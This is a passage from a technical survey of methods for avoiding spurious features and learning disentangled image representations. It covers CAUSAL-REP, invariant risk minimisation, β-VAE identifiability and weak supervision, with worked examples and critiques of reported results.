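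Holding $Z_1$ fixed is essential. If $Z_2$ agrees with $Z_1$ in 90% of examples, then $Y_1$ is positive in 71% of examples with $Z_2$ on and 24% of those with it off. Scoring $Z_2$ alone from these figures gives 0.47, even though it is entirely spurious. Wang and Jordan also report that the unconditional score of $Z_2$ rises as its correlation with $Z_1$ increases. The conditional score can therefore expose a spurious feature only if the core feature is also in the representation, or if the analysis adjusts for something that explains their correlation.

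### How CAUSAL-REP works

The graph behind the algorithm has arrows from $C$ to the pixels and from the pixels to the label. Nothing has arrows into both the pixels and the label, so there is no confounding to adjust for. The algorithm adjusts for $C$ because of rank degeneracy, which means that the pixels are nearly functions of one another, so many different functions fit the labels equally well. Adjusting for $C$ separates what the pixels share from what varies independently.

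1. **Infer the common cause.** Fit a factor model, in which a few hidden numbers per image generate all the pixels and the pixels are otherwise independent. Wang and Jordan use probabilistic principal component analysis, which is linear, or a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The model's best estimate of the hidden numbers serves as $c_i$ for image $i$.
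2. **Fit the label.** Predict the label from the current features $f(x_i)$ together with $c_i$.
3. **Improve the features.** Adjust $f$ to increase the sum of the logarithms of the conditional bounds over all its dimensions, then refit step 2, and repeat.
4. **Penalise features that $C$ explains.** This happens during step 3. A second penalty keeps the weights inside $f$ small.
5. **Fit a head.** Train a new classifier on $f(x)$ alone. It leaves out $C$, whose relation to the label may not hold in new data.

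With a linear model in step 2, and features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the score of feature $j$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \Bigl[(\beta_j f_{ij})^2 + 2\,\beta_j f_{ij}\,\gamma^\top(c_i-\bar c)\Bigr]$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight in the regression, $\gamma$ holds the weights of $C$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the feature is uncorrelated with $C$, this reduces to $n\beta_j^2/2\sigma^2$ for $n$ images. In effect, the algorithm looks for features that keep a large weight when $C$ is also in the regression.

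This score is better understood as a heuristic than as a guaranteed bound, because its derivation uses two successive approximations, one accurate when each image's term is close to 0 and the other when that term is close to 1.

The penalties in step 4 are

$$\lambda\left[\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d \log(1-R_j^2)\ -\ \alpha\lVert W\rVert^2\right]$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of feature $j$'s variance that $C$ explains in a regression, $W$ here stands for the weights inside $f$, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strengths. The logarithm is −0.7 for a feature that is half explained by $C$, −4.6 for one that is 99% explained, and goes to minus infinity as $R_j^2$ approaches 1.

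The penalty doesn't compare the features with each other. Suppose the label is $b$ plus noise, $a$ is an unrelated property, and both have variance 1. The features $a + 0.1b$ and $a$ get regression weights of 10 and −10, whose squares add up to 200. The pair $b$ and $a$ is much better, but its squared weights add up to only 1. The linear score can therefore favour two near-copies of an irrelevant property, because each weight measures the effect of a change that never occurs while the other feature is fixed.

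### The assumptions on real images

CAUSAL-REP requires that the input alone causes the label. This is plausible when, as Wang and Jordan assume, annotators label a photograph by what they see in it. It is less plausible for a photograph of a skin lesion labeled from a biopsy, since the disease causes both the label and the appearance of the skin.

In the two-cue example, the label comes first and both cues reflect it. With the core cue fixed at +1, switching the spurious cue from −1 to +1 raises the probability of a positive label from 32% to 99.4%. With the spurious cue fixed at +1, making the same switch in the core cue raises it from 68% to 99.4%. A researcher who mistook these differences for causal effects would score the spurious cue at 0.67 and the core cue at 0.32.

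Pinpointability means that the input determines $C$ exactly. It usually holds approximately when thousands of pixels depend on a few hidden numbers. Wang and Jordan check it by looking at the factor model's uncertainty about $C$. In one example they accept a variance below 0.01, a threshold they call subjective. But low uncertainty only shows that the input nearly determines $C$ under that factor model, and another factor model could give a different $C$ with equally low uncertainty.

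Positivity, as in the box test, means that a feature can still take all its values once $C$ is known. This conflicts with a detailed $C$. To reconstruct a bird well, a VAE has to encode it in its hidden numbers, and once those are known, little about the bird can still vary. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that the algorithm will miss core features that make pixels correlated, such as background and texture features. In their toy example, the inputs are $X_1$ and several near-copies of it. The factor model captures $X_1$, so the algorithm can learn only from the small differences that remain.

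So the algorithm discards features based on how much of the correlation between pixels they explain, not on whether they are spurious. On Waterbirds, it might remove the background, which covers most of the picture. If the task were to name the background instead, the algorithm might still remove it, even though it would then be the core feature.

The last assumption is that the features depend on only a few inputs, and that these inputs can occur in any combination. Wang and Jordan suggest using a few pixels that are far apart. This is unrealistic for photographs of birds, because a bill can appear anywhere in the picture and it takes many neighbouring pixels to show one. A typical ResNet-50 input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and top-layer features usually depend on nearly all of them. The penalty on squared weights doesn't limit the features to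 a few inputs, because it shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

### When core and spurious features always occur together

If the background matches the bird in every training image, the algorithm keeps neither feature. The factor model assumes that pixels are independent given $C$. If the bird and the background occupy different pixels but always agree, they can be independent given $C$ only if $C$ determines both. Then $R^2$ is 1 for each feature, which makes the penalty infinite.

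Standard training instead uses whichever feature is easier to learn, as it did on the stacked images with perfectly matching digits. Dropping both features is more cautious, but it leaves the head with little to predict from. It's impossible to tell from the data which feature is core, so someone has to supply that information, for example by collecting a few photos of birds on the wrong background.

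This is what should happen in theory. A fitted VAE won't capture $C$ perfectly, so in practice some of either feature may remain.

### Results on images

For Colored MNIST, Wang and Jordan coloured handwritten threes and eights red or green, so that colour was correlated with the digit. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, which limits accuracy to 75%, and reversed the relation between colour and digit in the test set. CAUSAL-REP used a VAE with 64 latent dimensions and learned 20 features with a small neural network. Its test accuracy stayed close to 75% at every strength of correlation. Ordinary top-layer features quickly became less accurate as the correlation grew, and were less accurate than CAUSAL-REP at correlations above 0.5. Changing the number of latent dimensions between 16 and 256 made little difference.

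The experiment suits the algorithm in two ways. Colour affects every pixel of the digit, so the VAE can easily encode it in $C$. The researchers also chose the colours before flipping the labels, so colour carries no information about the label once the digit is known. If they had flipped the labels first and matched the colours to the flipped labels, colour would have carried information about the label even once the digit was known.

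The CelebA experiments are harder. For each of seven pairs of attributes, the researchers chose 5,000 training photographs in which the target and a spurious attribute had a correlation of about 0.8 or 0.9. The correlation was about −0.8 in five of the test sets and close to zero in the two where gender was the spurious attribute. The table gives test accuracy with its spread.

| Target | Spurious attribute | CAUSAL-REP | Ordinary top layer | VAE features |
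|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes | 53.9% ± 3.6 | 51.4% ± 2.9 | 49.9% ± 1.2 |
| Arched eyebrows | Earrings | 52.1% ± 2.5 | 50.4% ± 2.2 | 49.4% ± 0.8 |
| Attractive | Necklace | 53.7% ± 2.2 | 50.5% ± 3.0 | 48.5% ± 1.8 |
| Black hair | Open mouth | 59.4% ± 3.3 | 56.6% ± 6.0 | 50.5% ± 1.0 |
| Moustache | Black hair | 52.5% ± 2.3 | 51.2% ± 3.7 | 54.0% ± 0.5 |
| Goatee | Male | 72.8% ± 7.3 | 56.6% ± 10.2 | 86.7% ± 16.5 |
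| Moustache | Male | 78.7% ± 6.6 | 55.5% ± 9.7 | 85.5% ± 21.2 |

CAUSAL-REP beats the ordinary top layer on all seven pairs, which is some evidence of a real improvement. But five of the gains are between 1.3 and 3.2 points, about the size of the spreads or smaller, and the accuracies for those pairs are mostly close to chance. A classifier that used only the spurious attribute would get about 10% on the reversed test sets if both attributes were balanced, so the ordinary top layer's 51% doesn't show complete reliance on the spurious attribute.

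The two large gains are for goatees and moustaches with gender as the spurious attribute. VAE features, learned without any labels, had a higher average on both, but the spreads are so wide that the ranking is uncertain. Wang and Jordan point out that only men have goatees or moustaches in their samples, which violates positivity. They describe the VAE's advantage as an exception at correlations near 0.9, but the VAE also led when moustaches were paired with black hair, at a correlation of 0.76.

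They also adapted the algorithm to unlabelled data by treating each image and its altered copies as a separate class. This resembles contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise copies of the same image. They compared the two methods on digits with both colour and position as spurious features. Training contrastive learning on copies with shifted positions removed its reliance on position but not on colour. Its accuracy fell at correlations above 0.7, while CAUSAL-REP's stayed close to the maximum. Adding recoloured copies might have fixed the problem, but a researcher would need to suspect colour beforehand to know to add them.

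### Results on text

Wang and Jordan inserted the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random into positive training reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp. Logistic regression gave these words the largest weights, and its accuracy dropped on test reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy hardly changed, but many of its top words don't express an opinion either. One Yelp dimension consists of phrases such as "if you", "want" and "you are", and one Tripadvisor dimension is about the front desk. CAUSAL-REP avoided the inserted words, but that doesn't show that the words it chose cause the rating.

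Reviews also violate the assumption that the input causes the label, because a customer's experience determines both the stars and the text.

A more realistic test used two sets of film reviews and one of Kindle books, with naturally occurring spurious words.

| Dataset | Ordinary test: logistic regression | Ordinary test: CAUSAL-REP | Shifted test: logistic regression | Shifted test: CAUSAL-REP |
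|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP was more accurate on every shifted test set and less accurate on every ordinary one. On Kindle, it gained 10.4 points on shifted data and lost 23.2 points on ordinary data, so it would be more accurate overall only if more than 69% of the reviews came from the shifted distribution. That threshold is 75% for IMDB-S and 32% for IMDB-L. For someone who doesn't know whether to expect shifted data, CAUSAL-REP looks like a good choice only on IMDB-L.

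### Using several environments instead

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is another method for learning causal features. It needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras, and a record of which environment each example came from. It relies on the assumption that a core feature predicts the label in the same way in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label varies.

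*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) states the condition formally. Let $\Phi$ be the representation, $w$ the classifier on top of it, and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. IRM minimises the total loss over environments,

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

so the same classifier must be the best possible one for $\Phi$ in each environment separately.

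In the two-cue example, suppose the spurious cue matches the label 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. The best weight on that cue alone is 2.94 in the first and 1.39 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. The core cue matches the label 90% of the time in both environments, so its best weight is 2.20 in each and it satisfies IRM's condition. With only one environment, every representation satisfies the condition when paired with its best classifier, and IRM is the same as standard training. This is why Wang and Jordan emphasise that CAUSAL-REP works with a single dataset.

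Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult, so a practical version called IRMv1 adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is large if multiplying all the scores by a constant slightly above or below 1 would noticeably reduce the loss in some environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that IRMv1 can miss the right features even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples, and can then do worse in new environments than standard training. They also found IRMv1 extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

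A model can also fail by learning nothing, which is probably how IRMv1 avoided colour in one experiment on Colored MNIST. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a test loss of 1.44 for standard training on one version of the dataset and 0.58 for an oracle. With one of two optimisation methods, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on both the training and the test data, which is exactly what a model gets by giving both classes a probability of 50%. The other optimisation method brought the training loss down to 0.62, but the test loss was still 0.69.

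IRM can also fail when there are too few environments. Suppose there are two spurious features, each with a variance of 1 within a class. In the first environment, their averages are 3 and 1 for positive examples and −3 and −1 for negative ones. In the second, the two features swap averages. Each feature's usefulness changes between environments, but their sum averages ±4 in both, so IRM can't distinguish it from a core feature. In a third environment where both features average ±3, the sum would average ±6, so IRM could reject it, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) analyses this problem for linear classifiers, where IRM can fail unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Since backgrounds in photographs vary in many ways, a handful of environments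 may not be enough.

IRM relies on environment labels to separate core from spurious features, while CAUSAL-REP relies on assumptions about how the pixels are generated. If someone can label a few hundred examples by group, retraining the head is simpler than either method, and its results on standard benchmarks are much better established.

### Later methods based on the same probabilities

More recent work has applied the PNS in other settings. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses it for networks that must learn new classes over time. Yang and colleagues apply it to data from new domains, and their approach is more similar to CAUSAL-REP.

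Their algorithm, CaSN, learns a representation $c$ of each image without inferring a common cause of the pixels. It also learns an alternative $\bar c$ at least a distance $\delta$ from $c$. A linear classifier should predict the right label from $c$ and the opposite label from $\bar c$. The training loss adds the error rate on $c$ to the rate at which $c$ and $\bar c$ get the same prediction. Part of the network is trained to produce the $\bar c$ that maximizes this loss, while the rest is trained to minimize it. The basic version needs no environment labels, but two variants use them, one to compute the IRM penalty and the other to make the features' distribution similar in every environment.

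Yang and colleagues first tested CaSN on simulated data with a known necessary and sufficient cause. They measured how strongly the learned representation depended on each simulated feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the spurious correlation was weak, the scores were 0.90 for the true cause and 0.13 for the spurious features. When it was strong, the true cause scored 0.91, but the score for the spurious features rose to 0.37. Because the representation still depended partly on the spurious features, a new head could still rely on them.

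They then used two image benchmarks with four domains each, training on three and testing on the fourth. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

| Method | PACS, average | PACS, worst domain | VLCS, average | VLCS, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 64.3% |
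| IRM | 83.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| CaSN | 86.0% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 64.8% |
| CaSN with IRM penalty | 83.5% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 65.7% |
| CaSN with similar distributions | 85.5% | 80.2% | 78.1% | 65.9% |

The worst-domain figures here are the lowest of the four accuracies in each row. The paper's column of minima lists 81.4% for the last method on PACS, but that is its accuracy on cartoons, and it scored only 80.2% on sketches. The PACS minima listed for several competing methods are also too high.

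The best version of CaSN beats standard training in the worst domain by 0.9 points on PACS and 1.6 points on VLCS. Standard training has standard errors of 1.0 and 0.9 points in those domains. Adding the IRM penalty made CaSN worse than standard training on PACS. The gains are too small to justify replacing a downloaded network's features with features trained this way.

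## Training a network to give disentangled dimensions

A representation can encode only core features and still mix them all in every unit, so using a causal criterion to choose what to encode doesn't make individual units interpretable. Most attempts to train networks with one factor per unit use no labels and start from the variational autoencoder (VAE). They can't succeed from images alone without further assumptions, and much of the later research studies what extra information is enough.

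### The β-VAE objective

A VAE consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each unit of a short code. Each unit's value is a random draw, $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. The decoder reconstructs the image from $z$. After training, researchers usually use the means as the representation.

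The β-VAE is a version designed for disentanglement. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, write the quantity it maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(x\mid z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images. The prior $p(z)$ is fixed in advance, usually as independent standard normals. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and usually larger in a β-VAE.

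With Gaussian units, the divergence is

$$\sum_i \tfrac12\bigl(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero if every unit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, but then the code is pure noise. To carry information, a unit needs means that differ between images or smaller noise, and both increase the penalty. If a unit has noise of standard deviation 0.1 and an overall variance of 1 across the dataset, its average penalty is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Burgess and colleagues treat the penalty as an upper bound on how much information the code transmits about each image, so β sets how heavily training penalizes that information.

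A large β makes reconstructions worse. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) shows that β controls the assumed amount of noise in the pixels. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, setting β to 4 has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance by four, so the code can leave out finer details. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) also derives the trade-off between poorer reconstructions and units that are closer to conditionally independent as β increases.

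### Why a larger β might line up the axes

Burgess and colleagues suggest that β-VAE separates factors because some contribute more than others to reconstruction. They tested this on dSprites, a dataset of drawn shapes, by passing the true factors through noisy channels and slowly increasing the channels' total capacity. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only the shape's position. From about 6 nats, it also transmitted the size. Reconstructions also had the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8 nats.

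A VAE's encoder can set a different noise level for each unit, but it can't correlate the noise between units. Training therefore favors putting factors of unequal importance in separate units. Suppose two independent factors each have variance 1, and errors of variance $v_1$ and $v_2$ in them add $50v_1+5v_2$ to the reconstruction loss. With one factor per unit and β = 1, the best noise variances are 0.01 and 0.1, and the total loss, including the penalty, is 4.45.

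If the units instead carry the sum and the difference of the factors, both rescaled to variance 1, noise in either unit spreads equally over the two factors, so the encoder can no longer give the important one more precision. The lowest possible loss is then 5.01. Raising β to 4 increases the advantage of giving each factor its own unit from 0.55 to 2.21. But if the loss weights errors in the two factors equally, the advantage is zero at every β.

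Raising β strengthens an existing preference for certain axes but does not create one. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reinterprets the β-VAE objective as an ordinary VAE objective with the prior raised to the power β. For a standard normal prior, this gives a normal distribution with variance 1/β, which has the same shape in every direction, so the preference has to come from the encoder's uncorrelated noise. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* finds that this noise encourages the conditions needed for disentanglement only on average, and concludes that VAEs tend to disentangle, but unreliably.

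### Why images alone can't determine the axes

Suppose the true factors $z$ are independent standard normals and a decoder $g$ turns them into images. Rotating the factors gives $z' = Rz$, whose entries are also independent standard normals. The decoder $g(R^{-1}z')$ produces the same images with the same frequencies. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that the model is not identifiable, which means that even with unlimited images we could not tell whether $z$ or $z'$ generated them.

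This resembles the freedom to rotate a classifier's top layer, except that here the prior, rather than the head, leaves the rotation undetermined. Replacing the normal distribution, which is unusually symmetric, with another prior would not solve the problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every unit without changing the distribution of the code.

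Uniform factors provide an example. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Then

$$z'_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(z_1)+\Phi^{-1}(z_2)}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad z'_2=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(z_1)-\Phi^{-1}(z_2)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

are also independent and uniform. The formulas stretch the square into a normal distribution, rotate it and squeeze it back. The point (0.9, 0.5) moves to about (0.82, 0.82), and a change in either factor changes both new units.

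The theorem doesn't rule out learning disentangled dimensions on particular datasets. Real images may have structure that suits the network's inductive biases, which are the assumptions built into it and its training, such as the uncorrelated noise above. But success then depends on those biases matching the data, which we can't confirm from the images alone.

### Twelve thousand models

To see how well the biases work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models. They used β-VAE and five related methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets. The methods differ mainly in how they push the units of the code towards independence.

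On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores, so people could not rely on them to recognise the good runs. The researchers also tried choosing a setting by its score on one dataset and using it elsewhere. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was also different, which is little better than choosing at random.

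Stronger penalties generally made the units of the randomly drawn codes less correlated, but unintentionally made their means, which people use as features, more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means.

All these experiments used datasets whose factors vary independently, which is the most favourable case for methods that reward independence.

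### Correlated factors

A spurious correlation breaks that independence assumption. If most waterbirds appear on water, a unit for the bird and a unit for the background will be correlated, and the VAE's independent prior will fit them badly. On the Waterbirds training set, a model that drew bird type and background independently, each with the right frequency, would lose 0.37 nats of log-likelihood per image compared with one that drew them from their joint distribution.

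Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove that a model with an independent prior can reach the best possible likelihood on correlated factors only if its code is entangled. For two normal factors of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the sum and the difference are independent. A code that uses these, rescaled to variance 1, matches the prior exactly. A code with one unit per factor loses

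$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.9^2)=0.83\ \text{nats}$$

per image. Without correlation, the objective may have no preference between pure and mixed units. With correlation, it can actively prefer mixed ones.

Träuble and colleagues tested whether the inductive biases could overcome this by training 4,260 models, most of them with the six methods from the earlier experiment. They correlated one pair of factors in each dataset, such as object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, a set of rendered 3D scenes. Another dataset, MPI3D, shows a robot arm. The table gives an entanglement score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

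| Correlation during training | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.20 (0.16) |
| Medium | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Weakest | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.15) |
| None | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.15) |

On all three datasets, the pair became more entangled as their correlation increased, though the effect was much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one unit typically followed the two factors as they rose together and another followed departures from that pattern, like the sum and difference above. The problem didn't show up in disentanglement scores averaged over all factors, because the uncorrelated factors were still well separated.

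A few labels were enough to remove much of the entanglement after training. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled units, fitted a linear regression from them to the two true factors, and replaced the units with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. For the medium correlation, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to that of the uncorrelated pairs. This method can fail if the two factors are spread over more units, or if one of them is a category with no natural order, such as colour.

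### A second observed variable

One way to restore identifiability is to record something else with each image, such as the time, the camera or a class label. Independent component analysis (ICA), the field that studies how to recover independent sources from their mixtures, calls this an auxiliary variable $u$. Khemakhem and colleagues replace the VAE's fixed prior with one that depends on it:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_i p(z_i\mid u)$$

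The factors must be independent once $u$ is known, but they can be correlated overall.

An auxiliary variable, such as the camera, can rule out a rotation if the factors' variances change with it. Suppose two independent factors both have variance 1 on one camera, but have variances 4 and 1 on another. If the units are the sum and the difference of the factors, each divided by $\sqrt2$, they are uncorrelated on the first camera but have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 on the second. The model requires the units to be independent on each camera, which rules out these mixed units.

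If only the averages change between cameras, the data still can't rule out a rotation of the factors. When the factors are normal with variance 1 on both cameras, their sum and difference are independent on each camera, whatever the averages are. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered up to an invertible matrix $A$ and a separate transformation of each factor. They can often reduce $A$ to a reordering, but only by excluding, roughly, models where $u$ changes only the averages.

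Using the label as $u$ looks promising for spurious correlations because, in the two-cue example, the core and spurious cues are correlated overall but independent within each class, as the method requires. However, two classes that differ mainly in their averages wouldn't provide enough variation to determine the axes. The method also doesn't identify which recovered factor is core.

The original ICA approach, described by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), trains a classifier instead of a VAE. The classifier distinguishes real pairs of $x$ and $u$ from pairs where $u$ has been shuffled. To do this well, the network has to learn how the data vary with $u$. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the guarantees for both approaches apply only as the number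 of examples goes to infinity, so they don't show how much data to collect.

### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Nearby video frames often differ in only a few factors. For example, a robot arm may bend one joint while its other joints and the background stay the same. If each unit encodes one joint, only one unit changes, but if two units encode the sum and difference of two joint angles, bending either joint changes both. A method that selects codes in which few units change between frames can therefore rule out the mixture.

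*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that unlimited pairs of images that differ in only some factors are enough to recover the factors, except for their order and a separate transformation of each. The method needs to be given the number of factors that differ in each pair, but not which ones. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, and that the process that generates images from them is invertible. It also assumes enough variety in which factors stay the same, because two factors that always change together can't be separated.

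Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't even need the number of changes:

1. Encode both images, which gives two distributions for each unit.
2. Compute the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the two distributions of unit $i$.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest $\delta_i$.
4. Treat units below the threshold as unchanged, and replace their two distributions with an average.
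5. Reconstruct both images from the resulting codes and train with the β-VAE objective.

If the divergences for four units were 0.1, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1, the threshold would be 2.05, and the images would have to share values for the three units below it. Averaging those values forces any difference between the images into the remaining unit.

Locatello and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five datasets and report that pairs of images were enough to learn disentangled codes reliably. Träuble and colleagues then tested the method on data with correlated factors. Models trained with pairs were much better disentangled than models trained without them, and many reached a perfect DCI score at every strength of correlation. The main experiment suited the method, because the images in each pair differed in exactly one factor.

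The pairs must also vary the factors that the network should separate. A video of a duck swimming shows the same bird in many poses, which helps separate the bird from its pose. But it doesn't help separate bird type from background unless the duck leaves the water. Pasting one bird onto two backgrounds would provide the missing pairs, and this would be easy to do for the Waterbirds dataset.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses what three other kinds of partial supervision can each guarantee: labels for some factors, pairs of images that share a factor, and rankings of two images by a factor.

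### Independent support as a training penalty

Wang and Jordan try to do without extra information by requiring independent support instead of statistical independence. Independent support is the box-filling condition from their entanglement test, and correlated factors can also meet it. In the preprint of their paper, they prove that, under certain conditions, two box-filling representations that carry the same information can differ only in the order of their units and a separate transformation of each unit.

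The theorem's conditions at the edges of the box exclude the mixed uniform factors above, which would otherwise be a counterexample because they fill a square just as the originals do. The theorem requires the transformation to stay invertible at the edges, but when $z_1$ reaches 1, both mixed units reach 1 whatever the value of $z_2$, so the whole edge collapses into a corner. As printed, the theorem even requires every unit of one representation to be an invertible function of every unit of the other. That would rule out the disentangled case too, so the condition presumably applies only to units that depend on each other.

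Training without supervision requires these conditions, which restrict how the learned units may relate to the true factors. Nobody can check whether the conditions hold without knowing those factors.

Wang and Jordan add their independence-of-support score to the VAE loss as a penalty. They tested this on four datasets with factor correlations of about 0.8 and measured disentanglement with a score that uses the true factors. The penalised VAE gave more disentangled codes than an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and two methods that penalise statistical dependence. A stronger penalty improved disentanglement further without noticeably reducing the model's likelihood. By contrast, the β-VAE penalty encourages separation by limiting information.

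The algorithm computes the score on small batches of images, which could be a problem when some combinations are rare. About 47% of random batches of 64 Waterbirds training images would contain no waterbird on land. In such batches, even a perfectly disentangled code would have an empty corner, and the penalty would push the network to fill it. Larger batches or balanced sampling would help, though balanced sampling requires group labels.

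In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth and colleagues (2023) require only that the values of each pair of units fill a rectangle, which is easier to estimate than a full box. They too found that this recovered correlated factors better than earlier methods did.

### What class labels determine

Class labels are a kind of auxiliary variable, so an ordinary classifier may already have some of the information that a VAE lacks. Suppose two networks, with top layers $h$ and $h'$, give the same class probabilities for every image. The difference between the scores of class $k$ and class 1 must then be the same in both:

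$$(w_k-w_1)\cdot h(x)+b_k-b_1=(w'_k-w'_1)\cdot h'(x)+b'_k-b'_1$$

With $d$ units and at least $d+1$ classes, there are enough of these equations to solve for $h'$, provided that the weight differences in each head point in $d$ independent directions. The solution has the form

$$h'(x)=A\,h(x)+a$$

for an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $a$. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) prove a result of this type in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, for a family of models that includes classifiers. Two networks that fit the labels equally well can therefore have very different units, yet contain the same information in a form that a linear probe can read.

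This compares networks with each other and not with the true factors. A further assumption closes the gap. Let the factors $z$ of class $k$ be normal with mean $m_k$ and variance 1 in every direction, and let each image determine its factors. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(1\mid x)}=(m_k-m_1)\cdot z+\text{constant}$$

so a network with the correct probabilities must have score differences that are linear in the true factors. If the classes are varied enough and the top layer has as many units as there are factors, $h$ itself is a linear function of $z$. Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a similar result for factors that lie on a sphere and cluster around a centre for each class. They also found that linear probes could recover the factors on standard disentanglement datasets, and stand-ins for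 such factors from networks trained on ImageNet. There is an earlier parallel in ICA: *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes a 2016 result by Hyvärinen and Morioka in which an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, also allows recovery up to a linear map.

If the assumptions hold, they justify the usual practice of reusing a top layer with a new linear head. Core and spurious features each have their own direction, so the head can keep the core features and cancel the spurious ones. The assumptions don't guarantee that any single unit is interpretable, because $A$ can still mix every factor into every unit. Khemakhem and colleagues' result has the same limit when the auxiliary variable changes only the averages.

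The assumptions are also hard to meet. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 units in its top layer, but its 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent score differences, so at least 1,049 directions of that layer remain undetermined. With two classes, the labels determine only one direction. In the two-cue example that direction is $2.20\,c+2.94\,s$, and no linear head can separate the cues if the top layer contains nothing else.

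The labels do not determine a factor whose average is the same in every class, such as coat colour in the cat-or-dog example. The derivation also needs overlapping classes, so that the correct probabilities vary within a class. If every image clearly belongs to one class, the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, and neural collapse can remove the differences within each class.

### Many tasks with sparse heads

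A linear map that mixes the factors also gives the heads more nonzero weights, which suggests a way to fix the axes. In the example of bill shape $c_1$ and foot webbing $c_2$, the factors are again independent with variance 1, and each of two heads predicts one of them. If each unit holds one factor, each head needs a single weight of 1. If the units are the sum and the difference of the factors divided by $\sqrt2$, each head needs two weights of size 0.71.

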